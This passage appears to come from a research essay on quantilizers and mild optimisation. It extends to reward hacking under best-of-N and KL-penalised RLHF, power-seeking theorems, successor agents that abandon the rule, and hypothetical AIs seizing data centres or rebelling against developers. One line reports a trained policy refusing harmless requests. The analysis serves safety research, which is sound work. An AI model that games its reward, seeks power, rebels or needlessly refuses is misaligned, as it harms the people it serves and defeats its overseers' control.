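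This needn't be a disaster, because Taylor's bound covers the program too, as long as the hidden cost of launching it includes everything it later does. If one in 10,000 of the trader's programs causes a crash, these programs cause crashes on two mornings in a million under γ, and on at most two in 100,000 under the 0.1-quantilizer. But the trader's record covers only programs that people were able to write. A much more capable agent could launch a program that searches far harder, and the designers would have to guess how often people would do that if they could, and how much harm would follow.

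Arbital's *Mild optimization* suggests that even a person who only wants to avoid unreasonable effort might, if intelligent enough, get lazy and build an AI to do the job.

Designers can't easily ban delegation either, because it comes in degrees. Even a thermostat optimises the temperature of a room, and an agent could take the top-ranked option instead of a random good one at many points in its own reasoning. Arbital proposes that any optimising done by what the agent builds should count towards the agent's own limit, so that it could build a helper as mild as itself but not a stronger one. This seems the right aim, but it requires a measure of optimisation that works for machines nobody has designed yet.

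### Whether the rule survives a redesign

Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilizing would "tile", meaning that each version of the agent would pass the rule on to the next. A quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a new agent. The rule ranks successors, like any other plan, by expected proxy utility, and a maximiser ranks high.

Suppose the agent has to choose a decision rule for its successor, which will then choose among the five plans A to E. Plan E has a hidden harm of 100. The base distribution γ comes from human engineers making the same choice of rule.

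| Successor | Chance under γ | Proxy utility | Hidden cost | Chance under a 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 60% | 3.52 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 35% | 7.20 | 10 | 50% |
| Maximiser | 5% | 10 | 100 | 50% |

The agent's expected hidden cost is now 55, compared with 10 if it had chosen among the five plans itself. Taylor's bound still holds, because the engineers' choices have an average cost of 9.1, which makes the limit 91. But designers who had measured only the cost of ordinary trading, which is 1, would have expected a limit of 10. If every quantilizer chose its successor this way, the chance of still having a quantilizer after five redesigns would be about 3 per cent.

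Arbital describes quantilizing more hopefully than Demski and Garrabrant do, as possible progress towards a mild optimiser that stays mild. It calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer approves of its own way of thinking but may also approve of others. It argues that a quantilizer isn't just as willing to become a maximiser. The two views are compatible, because the base distribution limits how often a quantilizer abandons its rule, but nothing makes it prefer to keep the rule.

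Designers have a good defence against the tiling objection if γ covers whole policies and they know its average hidden cost, including the harm done by successors. Any policy that builds a very harmful optimiser must then be rare under γ, since otherwise the average would be higher. The objection therefore adds another requirement for γ. This requirement is hard to meet because building new optimisers may be the normal way to do a difficult task, and plans that do so could then make up most of the top of the ranking.

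A human-like base distribution γ protects better against self-modification than against building successors. People aren't quantilizers, so they never edit their own code to stop quantilizing, and a γ that accurately copied their behaviour would give that action almost no probability. It would give more probability to building separate agents, because people do that.

Quantilizers are not unusually bad at tiling, which is an unsolved problem for most decision rules. Tiling is hard because an agent has to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict in detail. Demski and Garrabrant report that the results so far cover only limited rules, such as satisficing. According to Arbital's *Other-izing*, it is an open problem to find a reflectively stable rule, other than maximising or satisficing, that suits agents with limited computing power.

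### Goals that favour power

An agent could also cause trouble without building anything, by gathering resources or avoiding shutdown because doing so helps it achieve its goal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli show that this tendency doesn't depend on maximising. Their theorems cover many decision rules, including a version of quantilizing.

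Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that an agent with goal θ brings about an outcome in A. Permuting a goal means keeping the same list of utilities but swapping which outcomes get them. A decision rule is simply retargetable from A to B if there is a single permutation φ such that, for every goal θ,

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φθ) > f(A | φθ).

In other words, the same swap turns every goal that favours A into one that favours B. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, when such a swap exists, at least as many permuted versions of any goal favour B as favour A. If n suitable swaps exist and always lead to different goals, at least n times as many versions favour B as favour A.

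They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose a nearby ghost can kill Pac-Man, or he can escape and end up with a cherry or an apple. A is death and B contains the two fruits. Let γ give each outcome a probability of one third, and let q = 0.5. The quantilizer then picks the best outcome two thirds of the time and the second best one third of the time.

| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Chance of dying | Chance of surviving |
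|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 67% | 33% |
| 5, 10, 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 33% | 67% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0 | 100% |

Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry turns both goals that favour death into goals that favour survival. Four of the six goals favour survival because there are two fruits and one ghost. If survival led to 1,000 endings, at least 1,000 permuted goals would favour it for every one that favoured death. Survival is harmless in Pac-Man, but the same counting applies to any outcomes that an agent can reach only by gaining power.

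Averaged over the six goals, the chance of dying is one third, whatever the value of q. With this γ, quantilizing makes the agent pursue its goal less consistently, but does not, on average, make it less likely to choose the options that need power.

The result for quantilizers assumes that γ is uniform over outcomes, which is very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. Reaching a random destination takes a working car and a competent driver, so reaching an outcome drawn from this γ already takes a great deal of skill and, in many environments, a great deal of power.

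A human-like γ can reverse the result. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one ordinary way or in two ways that involve seizing a data centre, and γ gives these three options probabilities of 98, 1 and 1 per cent. With q = 0.1, the agent seizes the data centre at most 20 per cent of the time, whatever its goal. Swapping utilities therefore can't make seizure the more likely choice, so the rule isn't retargetable towards seizure. But with q = 0.01, four of the six permuted goals make seizure certain, as they would for a maximiser.

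By Taylor's bound, if plans that seek power have a total probability of p under γ, a quantilizer with q above 2p chooses one less than half the time, whatever its goal. So a human-like γ protects against kinds of power-seeking that people rarely attempt, such as taking over a country. It protects much less against earning money or acquiring influence, which people do all the time, and a demanding task may require a q below 2p anyway.

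Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more useful training methods will usually be more retargetable, since a method that can teach an agent many tasks can also teach it tasks that require power. A human-like quantilizer fits this pattern. At q = 1 it ignores its goal, so changing the goal doesn't change its behaviour. As q falls, the goal affects its behaviour more.

### What counting goals can show

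The theorem counts goals but doesn't give the probability that a real agent has one of them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes this objection to the 2021 theorem that Turner and Tadepalli built on. An agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. If designers chose a goal by shuffling utilities at random, the proportion of dangerous permutations would be the probability of danger, but they don't.

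Thorstad also separates the claim that power is useful for many goals from the claim that agents will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would help with most of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, out of concern for other people's welfare and the rule of law. The theorems don't establish how much an agent would sacrifice for power.

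Another of Thorstad's objections is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland, unless a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as much the same. In that case, the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour.

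For a quantilizer with a uniform γ, however, the number of states does affect behaviour. If we add 97 equally good Dreamland outcomes to the ghost and the two fruits, 97 per cent of γ is in Dreamland. With q = 0.5, the agent goes there at least 94 per cent of the time, even if it would prefer a fruit. Its behaviour therefore depends on whether we describe the same harmless activity as one outcome or 97, which is another reason not to use a uniform γ.

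Turner and Tadepalli don't claim to prove that people will build AI that seeks power over the world. They say their results are no cause for concern if an AI shares human interests, and don't apply if its decisions aren't retargetable. Their work is best read as a warning that designers can't rely on a milder decision rule to make up for a carelessly chosen goal.

### One goal and many plans

Kwa's *The murderous shortcut* avoids Thorstad's complaint by fixing the goal as a tower of N bricks and counting the plans that achieve it. Its plans also have unequal probabilities, which makes it a better test of a human-like γ than Pac-Man.

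In the harsh version of the game, where the clumsy operator knocks over wobbly bricks, pressing the button that kills the operator doubles the chance of a useful step from then on. Adding up over every moment at which the agent could press it gives

odds of murder ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁰ × (2ᴺ − 1).

In the mild version there is no such doubling, and the odds grow only in proportion to N at first.

Kwa reports that the pattern holds under many changes to the game, including a maze in which a murderous shortcut halves the distance. If the agent can press the button only on its first turn, murder becomes the more likely outcome at 66 bricks instead of 65. If each wobbly brick has a 50% chance of surviving the operator, the weight of murderous plans grows by a third per step instead of doubling, and murder becomes the more likely outcome only at 153 bricks.

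Kwa expects real ways of gaining power to work like this. His example is an AI that copies itself onto 1,000 servers and has many more options while the copies run. Building a maximiser early in a long project would have the same effect, so Taylor's reply about delegation is less reassuring for long plans. Even if plans drawn from γ almost never include building a maximiser, most of the plans that succeed may include it. A quantilizer favours those plans only if q is small enough to rule out plans that fail.

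### Aiming for a target range

Other researchers have looked for ways to restrain agents without relying on a random draw from γ. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* documents SatisfIA, a project by Jobst Heitzig and colleagues that published its first designs in 2024. Their agents try to meet constraints, called aspirations, instead of maximising a quantity. An aspiration might be to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees, or to achieve an expected score within a certain range.

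There are usually many ways to meet an aspiration, and they can differ greatly in safety. Suppose the target for the five plans is a mean score of 5.04, which is what a quantilizer with q = 0.5 achieves. An agent could meet it by choosing B 48 per cent of the time and C 52 per cent, with no hidden harm. It could also choose A 62 per cent of the time and E 38 per cent, with an expected harm of 38, compared with 2 for the quantilizer. Because the target alone gives no protection, the designers propose using explicit safety criteria, such as how much power the agent holds at each step, to choose among the plans that meet it. The result can be better than quantilizing if those criteria are good, and much worse if they aren't.

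A reader objected that the real problem is conflicting goals, not maximisation. An AI that wanted only a few trillion paperclips might still eliminate people because they could shut it down before it finished. The reader considered quantilizing a dead end for the same reason. One of the designers agreed that conflicting goals are a serious danger, and said that a system should refuse tasks that interfere with other people's foreseeable goals, perhaps with a human jury approving its plans. The project treats aspirations as one possible ingredient of safety, not a complete solution.

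Modest goals do have the advantage that people often have the resources to satisfy them. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such goals to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal to avoid starving, but hunger rarely causes crime where people can easily get food. On this view, an AI's unintended but easily satisfied wants are dangerous only if getting round its developers is the best way to satisfy them. This answers the paperclip objection for an AI that wants a thousand paperclips, which people could supply, but not for one that wants a few trillion.

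### Valuing each extra resource less

A proposal from Forethought in 2026 would make AIs risk-averse about resources. The agent still maximises expected utility, but each additional unit of resources adds less utility than the one before. Suppose an agent values an amount x at x/(x + 100), and its developers offer it 900 for cooperating, which gives it a utility of 0.9. A successful rebellion would bring it almost unlimited resources, with a utility of nearly 1, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. It rebels only if its chance of success is above about 90 per cent. Given the same offer, an agent that valued resources in proportion to their amount, and could gain a million by rebelling, would rebel if its chance of success were above 0.09 per cent.

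This admittedly won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain to succeed, but the proposal is meant for earlier and weaker systems. A reader worried that it would therefore prevent the failed rebellions that might warn people, leaving only rebellions that nobody could stop. The reply was that AIs could be paid to reveal evidence that they or other AIs were misaligned, which would warn people without the damage of a rebellion.

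Risk aversion and quantilizing protect against different things. If each of the five plans is certain to deliver its score, a risk-averse agent that gains any utility from a higher score still always picks E, so its caution doesn't help when the proxy overrates a plan. But because the agent is a maximiser, it has the usual reason to give its successors the same utility function, including the caution, though the proposal discusses whether AIs might reason their way out of it. The reply that called training a quantilizer an open problem also noted this compatibility with expected utility as a difference between the designs. Risk aversion is hard to train too, since an AI that turns down gambles during training may do so because it expects to lose them, not because it has little use for the winnings.

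## What quantilizers say about optimising language models

Most of the parts of a quantilizer already exist for language models, though training one for long tasks may be an open problem. A pretrained model gives every possible response a probability, so it can serve as the base distribution γ. A reward model, trained on people's comparisons of pairs of responses, serves as the proxy utility U, and the hidden cost is the amount by which its score for a response is too high. An action here is a whole response, so Taylor's bound covers everything in one response but not a series of responses chosen separately.

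Developers have two main ways to get higher-scoring responses. They can draw several and keep the highest-scoring one, or retrain the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

### Best-of-N has the same bound

Best-of-N draws N responses from γ and returns the one with the highest score. The chance that a given response appears among the N draws is at most N times its probability under γ, so the probability ratio never exceeds N. By Taylor's cost argument, the expected hidden cost is then at most N times that of a single draw, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. The same limit holds for any method that returns one of N draws from γ, however it chooses.

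The quantilizer scores higher on the proxy, as Taylor's optimality theorem implies. We can measure the gap by replacing each score with its percentile under γ, from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best, which spreads the scores evenly. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works through this case. The best of N draws has a probability density of N × u^(N − 1) at percentile u, which reaches N at the top, and its mean percentile is N/(N + 1). A 1/N-quantilizer draws evenly from the top 1/N, so its mean percentile is 1 − 1/(2N). For N = 10, the means are 0.91 for best-of-N and 0.95 for the quantilizer.

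Best-of-10 and the quantilizer can do different amounts of harm even though they have the same bound. If the hidden harm is spread evenly over the top tenth of responses, best-of-10 picks from that tenth 65 per cent of the time and does 6.5 times as much harm as γ, while the quantilizer always picks from it and does ten times as much. If all the harm is in the top thousandth, both do about ten times as much harm as γ.

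Researchers working on language models usually measure distance from γ by KL divergence, which changes the comparison. The table uses evenly spread scores, and its last row shows the best possible rule for a KL of 1.40 nats.

| Rule | Mean score | Highest probability ratio | KL from γ, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 0.909 | 10 | 1.40 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.950 | 10 | 2.30 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | 0.877 | 4.1 | 1.40 |
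| Best rule for this KL | 0.910 | 11 | 1.40 |

The quantilizer does best for a given highest probability ratio, while best-of-N does better for a given KL divergence and is close to the best possible. Which method is better depends on whether designers are more worried about the worst single response or a large average shift.

### What a KL penalty leaves open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model itself. A model trained only to raise its score would drift towards being a maximiser, so trainers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives the standard formula as the reward model's score minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference. The lecture traces this kind of control to work on dialogue agents in 2017, before large language models.

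If the reference model is γ, the policy that does best by this formula gives each response y the probability

P(y) = γ(y) × e^(U(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A very large λ gives an imitator and a λ close to zero gives a maximiser, so λ does a similar job to q.

But unlike a quantilizer, this policy responds to the size of a score as well as its rank. For the five plans A to E, with λ = 2, the policy picks E, the top scorer, about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent under γ. If the proxy overrated E even more and scored it 20 instead of 10, the policy would pick E 96 per cent of the time.

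Limiting KL doesn't solve this, because KL is an average over the trained model's responses. Suppose a model behaves exactly like γ 99 per cent of the time, and otherwise gives one particular response that γ would produce once in a trillion draws. That response is now ten billion times as likely as before, yet the KL is only about 0.22 nats. Best-of-10 has a much larger KL from γ, but never makes any response more than ten times as likely.

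### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa and two co-authors, treats the reward model's score as true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If scores under γ are heavy-tailed, then for any average score, however high, and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that score within that limit. If true utility is light-tailed and only the errors are heavy-tailed, these policies can have very high scores while being no more useful than γ.

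Suppose that γ produces a score above t with probability 1/t², for any t of at least 1, which makes the average score 2. A policy could raise the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a million to one in 100. Such scores average 2,000, so the policy's average would rise to about 22, at a KL divergence from γ of 0.08 nats. It could instead raise the chance of a score above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. The average would again be about 22, but the KL would be only 0.00015 nats. By targeting still higher scores, the policy could get the same average with an even smaller KL. A 0.1-quantilizer can't do this, and its average score is 6.3.

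Heavy-tailed errors can still be a problem for a quantilizer. Two of the paper's theorems concern drawing from γ conditional on the score passing a threshold, which is exactly what a quantilizer does when no scores tie. If the errors are independent of true utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, average true utility falls back to γ's average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a tiny q could therefore take many samples and do little better than γ. If the errors are independent but have very light tails, and true utility has no upper limit, average true utility grows without limit as the threshold rises.

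The researchers then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for the Llama sequences. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for the random sequences had a heavy tail.

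A search for sequences that Starling would score unusually highly found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that used the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats and gain only 0.03 in average score. This is encouraging for these two reward models, but it is weak evidence about later ones.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of true utility shouldn't make strong optimisation harmful, yet Gao and his co-authors had observed such harm. The likely explanation, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, is that the errors aren't independent, because whatever raises the error also tends to make a response worse. The paper concludes that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked.

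### Penalising chi-squared instead

*Correlated Proxies* recommends replacing KL with chi-squared divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so a response that becomes a million times as likely counts for about 14 in KL and a million in chi-squared.

The difference is large for rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million probability under γ, and designers set each kind of limit just loosely enough to allow a 0.1-quantilizer.

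| Limit | Highest chance of catastrophe it allows |
|---|---|
| Probability ratio of at most 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chi-squared of at most 9 | about 1 in 330 |
| KL of at most 2.30 nats | about 1 in 5 |

These are worst cases, and ordinary training may come nowhere near them. But they show how much protection a designer gives up by limiting an average instead of every response. A chi-squared limit restores much of that protection, but still allows 300 times the risk that the ratio limit does.

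*Correlated Proxies* also tested the two penalties on a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as the true reward. With the best penalty strength for each, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for using a penalty, but only weak evidence about which one to use, because the 0.13 gap between them is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27). The researchers also found that enough optimisation could exploit the larger reward model too.

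### How many draws are too many

Best-of-N can also go wrong as N grows. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the reward model probably overrates the highest-scoring of many responses.

They prove that, as N grows, average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking, which is too strong, because the result also allows true reward to improve steadily. The result is useful because it means true reward has at most one peak, so the peak isn't hard to search for.

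The peak comes early if, for example, a response's true value equals its percentile, except that the top 5 per cent of responses are worthless.

| N | Best-of-N | Quantilizer with q = 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0 |

Both methods can do badly if their settings are poorly chosen. Best-of-N peaks at N = 4. The quantilizer does better if the designers choose q well, reaching 0.69 at q = 0.31, but it is worse by N = 10 because it selects harder.

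Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the peak from a sample of responses that have both a proxy score and a true one. It can also tune two gentler methods. Soft best-of-N draws N responses and picks one at random, favouring high scores by an adjustable amount. Best-of-Poisson is ordinary best-of-N with a random number of draws. When scores are evenly spread, its KL is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for its average score. The cost bound applies to both methods, because the ratio is at most N for soft best-of-N and at most the average number of draws for best-of-Poisson.

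They first tried this with 60,000 responses to a single prompt, all from Pythia 1.4B, and a proxy they deliberately corrupted. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5 per cent, well-tuned soft best-of-N got about 10 per cent more true reward than plain best-of-N once N reached roughly 50.

A more realistic test used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. An established reward model, AlpacaRM, served as the true reward, and much smaller models trained on its preferences served as the proxies. Khalaf and colleagues trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where true reward rose and then fell as selection became stronger, tuning recovered the peak. With some proxies, any selection made the responses worse, so the best setting was to imitate the original model.

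HedgeTune needs true scores for calibration, perhaps from a judge that is impractical to use every time. A calibration sample can show where responses start to get gradually worse but, as with estimates of k, it will probably miss very rare disasters.

The problem also occurs when models control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that, as N grows, selection increasingly favours candidate actions whose predicted scores are too high. It tests soft selection as a remedy, with 75 candidates per choice.

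### Whether best-of-N is good enough

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) argued that when the reward model's squared error is small on average under γ, best-of-N can still fall short of the best achievable true reward, while a version with a chi-squared penalty reaches it. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat the penalised version in practice, either in quality or by needing fewer draws.

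They suggest that expected reward is the wrong thing to measure, because nobody observes a response's true reward as a number. People only say which of two responses they prefer. So Sriraman and Block use win rate, the chance that a response beats a fresh draw from γ according to the true preferences. Let ε be the chance that the reward model picks the wrong winner between two draws from γ, counting a disagreement about a tie as half an error. Compared with any rival policy, best-of-N's win rate then falls short by at most a constant times

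N × ε × log(1/ε) + the rival's excess.

The excess measures how much of the rival's probability lies on responses that are so much more likely under the rival than under γ that N draws can't reproduce their probability. The first term grows with N and represents reward hacking. Its derivation uses Taylor's step, since best-of-N makes any response at most N times as likely as it is under γ, and so turns an error rate of ε into at most Nε. Sriraman and Block also prove that no other method that draws and scores responses can have a much better guarantee.

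This settles less than it seems to, because win rate counts a slightly worse response and a disastrous one as the same single loss. In the stock trader example, crashing the market would count the same as picking a slightly worse share. The two papers don't contradict each other, and Sriraman and Block prove that a small ε can't guarantee a good expected reward. Win rate seems a sensible measure for a chatbot's tone, but it ignores the size of the loss, which is what matters for the harms that quantilizers are meant to limit.

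Because best-of-N still goes wrong when N is too large, Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalises a policy only for the part of its probability ratio above a chosen limit M. This penalty is at least as large as any possible gain, so the best policy gives the top-scoring responses exactly M times their probability under γ until the total reaches 1, and gives the rest zero probability. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

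Designers can run it with the usual sampling method for quantilizers, picking at random from the top N/M of N draws. According to the reward model, the exact rule beats a fresh draw with probability 1 − 1/(2M), or 95 per cent for M = 10, and for the sampled version this probability is lower by at most 1/N. M sets the strength of selection, so extra draws only make the sampling more accurate, but designers still have to choose M. The result is purely theoretical, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to stay more popular wherever people don't mind tuning N.

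Several of these results rely on bounded ratios. For best-of-N and the quantilizer, the bound follows from the rule. Sriraman and Block also extend their theorems to win rates against another model, such as a stronger chatbot, but for this they have to assume that the other model's ratio to γ never exceeds a constant L. The 2025 paper allows rivals with bounded ratios, which Sriraman and Block consider unrealistic for long responses. If a rival makes each of 1,000 words 1 per cent likelier, its ratio for the whole text is about 21,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart* does not assume bounded ratios, which is why its policies can go so far wrong.

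### Distrusting unusual responses

A quantilizer treats every response above its cut-off alike, whether or not there is reason to doubt the score. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) think that limits on the whole distribution are too conservative because they suppress good unusual responses along with bad ones. They instead lower the score of each response that the reward model probably can't evaluate accurately.

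They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts badly when a response is unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward score and then take the best of N as usual. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions, and they trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and, after the slash, at N = 512.

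| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward model minus error | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Error alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical-looking response worked best. On BigBench-Hard, which isn't only mathematics, choosing by reward model score at N = 512 gave a correct answer less than 2 per cent of the time.

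In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model gave the highest score among 1,000 responses to a laundry problem to a long, orderly explanation with the wrong answer in the wrong format. The penalty moved that response down to 996th place, and on another problem it moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. Part of this effect probably comes from a preference for the usual format, which happens to go with correct answers here. The penalty wouldn't stop a harmful response that looked typical. But the method never makes a response more than N times as likely as under γ, so Taylor's bound still holds.

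The same idea works during training. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) reduces the reward where the reward model is uncertain. A policy trained with an ordinary reward model learned to refuse harmless requests, while the policy trained with the uncertainty penalty kept answering them.

### Does a KL penalty amount to quantilizing?

Some people in AI safety forums argue that the field has been quantilizing by accident. RLHF with a KL penalty starts from a fairly trustworthy distribution and optimises it by a limited amount, which is what Taylor proposed. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* makes a related point in its title. The formula for P has the form of Bayes' rule, with γ as the prior and the reward as evidence. In a discussion of that paper, one commenter objects that a model should eventually give the response that looks best. Another replies that,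 if people will never be able to give good feedback on hard questions, staying close to existing data is an important protection against Goodhart's law, which is essentially the argument for quantilizers.

There is also evidence that the two approaches behave alike in practice. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the largest gain in score that any policy can make for a given KL. The logarithm of the ideal policy's ratio is U/λ minus a constant. Taking its average under P, and subtracting its average under γ, gives

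gain in mean score = λ × [KL(P‖γ) + KL(γ‖P)],

where the two terms measure the same gap in opposite directions. The researchers, who work at Apple, can estimate the gain from samples of the original model before any training. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-N came close to the limit, while the two standard training algorithms they tested, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove a related result for very long responses. Under simplifying assumptions about the model and the reward, the gap per token between best-of-N and ideal KL-limited training shrinks to zero, provided N grows exponentially with length.

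So on these tasks, designers who chose best-of-N for its firm limit on every response would lose very little score at a given KL. But they would need much more computing to produce each response. A KL of 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws, whereas a trained model needs one.

The resemblance fails in the cases Taylor cared about. A KL penalty sets no fixed limit on how much more likely any single response can become, so a badly inflated score can do unlimited damage. Monteiro Paes and colleagues confirm that the gap between training on a proxy and training on the true reward widens as the reward error grows or the penalty weakens. They prove that averaging several reward models helps, though this can only remove errors that the models don't share. Their estimate requires the average of e^(U/λ) under γ to be finite, a condition that unbounded heavy-tailed scores violate.

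Real training also doesn't match the formula exactly. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, describe PPO's handling of the KL constraint as ad hoc. Their method matched PPO on the stated objective in summarisation and dialogue, but an AI judge preferred their method's responses more often. Two models with about the same score on the penalised objective can evidently behave differently, so we may not be able to infer much about either from a proof about the ideal policy.

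The penalty keeps the model close to a reference. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this is usually the instruction-tuned model, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same kind of training. If trainers replace the reference after each stage, the penalties together don't limit total drift. Starting from γ, one ideal stage multiplies each probability by e^(U/λ), and a second stage does so again. After n stages, the policy is the one that a single stage would have produced with a penalty of λ/n. For the five plans with λ = 2, the chance of choosing E rises from 14 per cent after one stage to 97 per cent after five, so the final policy is nearly a maximiser even though each stage stayed close to its own reference.

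A KL penalty seems to be related to quantilizing but not a form of it. It gives similar results as long as the reward model's errors are moderate and the reference stays fixed. But it doesn't give Taylor's guarantee, which was the reason to prefer quantilizers to other ways of limiting an optimiser.

Researchers still treat the penalty as standard. Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2026) and Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) both list KL-constrained training and best-of-N among the most common methods. These are researchers' descriptions of the field, not training reports from the developers of the strongest models, so they don't show how many of those developers still use the penalty, how strong they make it, or how often they reset the reference.

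No developer appears to have announced using a quantilizer. *Correlated Proxies* mentions quantilizers only in a list of other approaches. Sriraman and Block arrived at the exact rule through work on efficient sampling and don't cite Taylor. The clearest examples of deliberately built quantilizers are still small research projects, such as Carey's agents for Hopper and Video Pinball.
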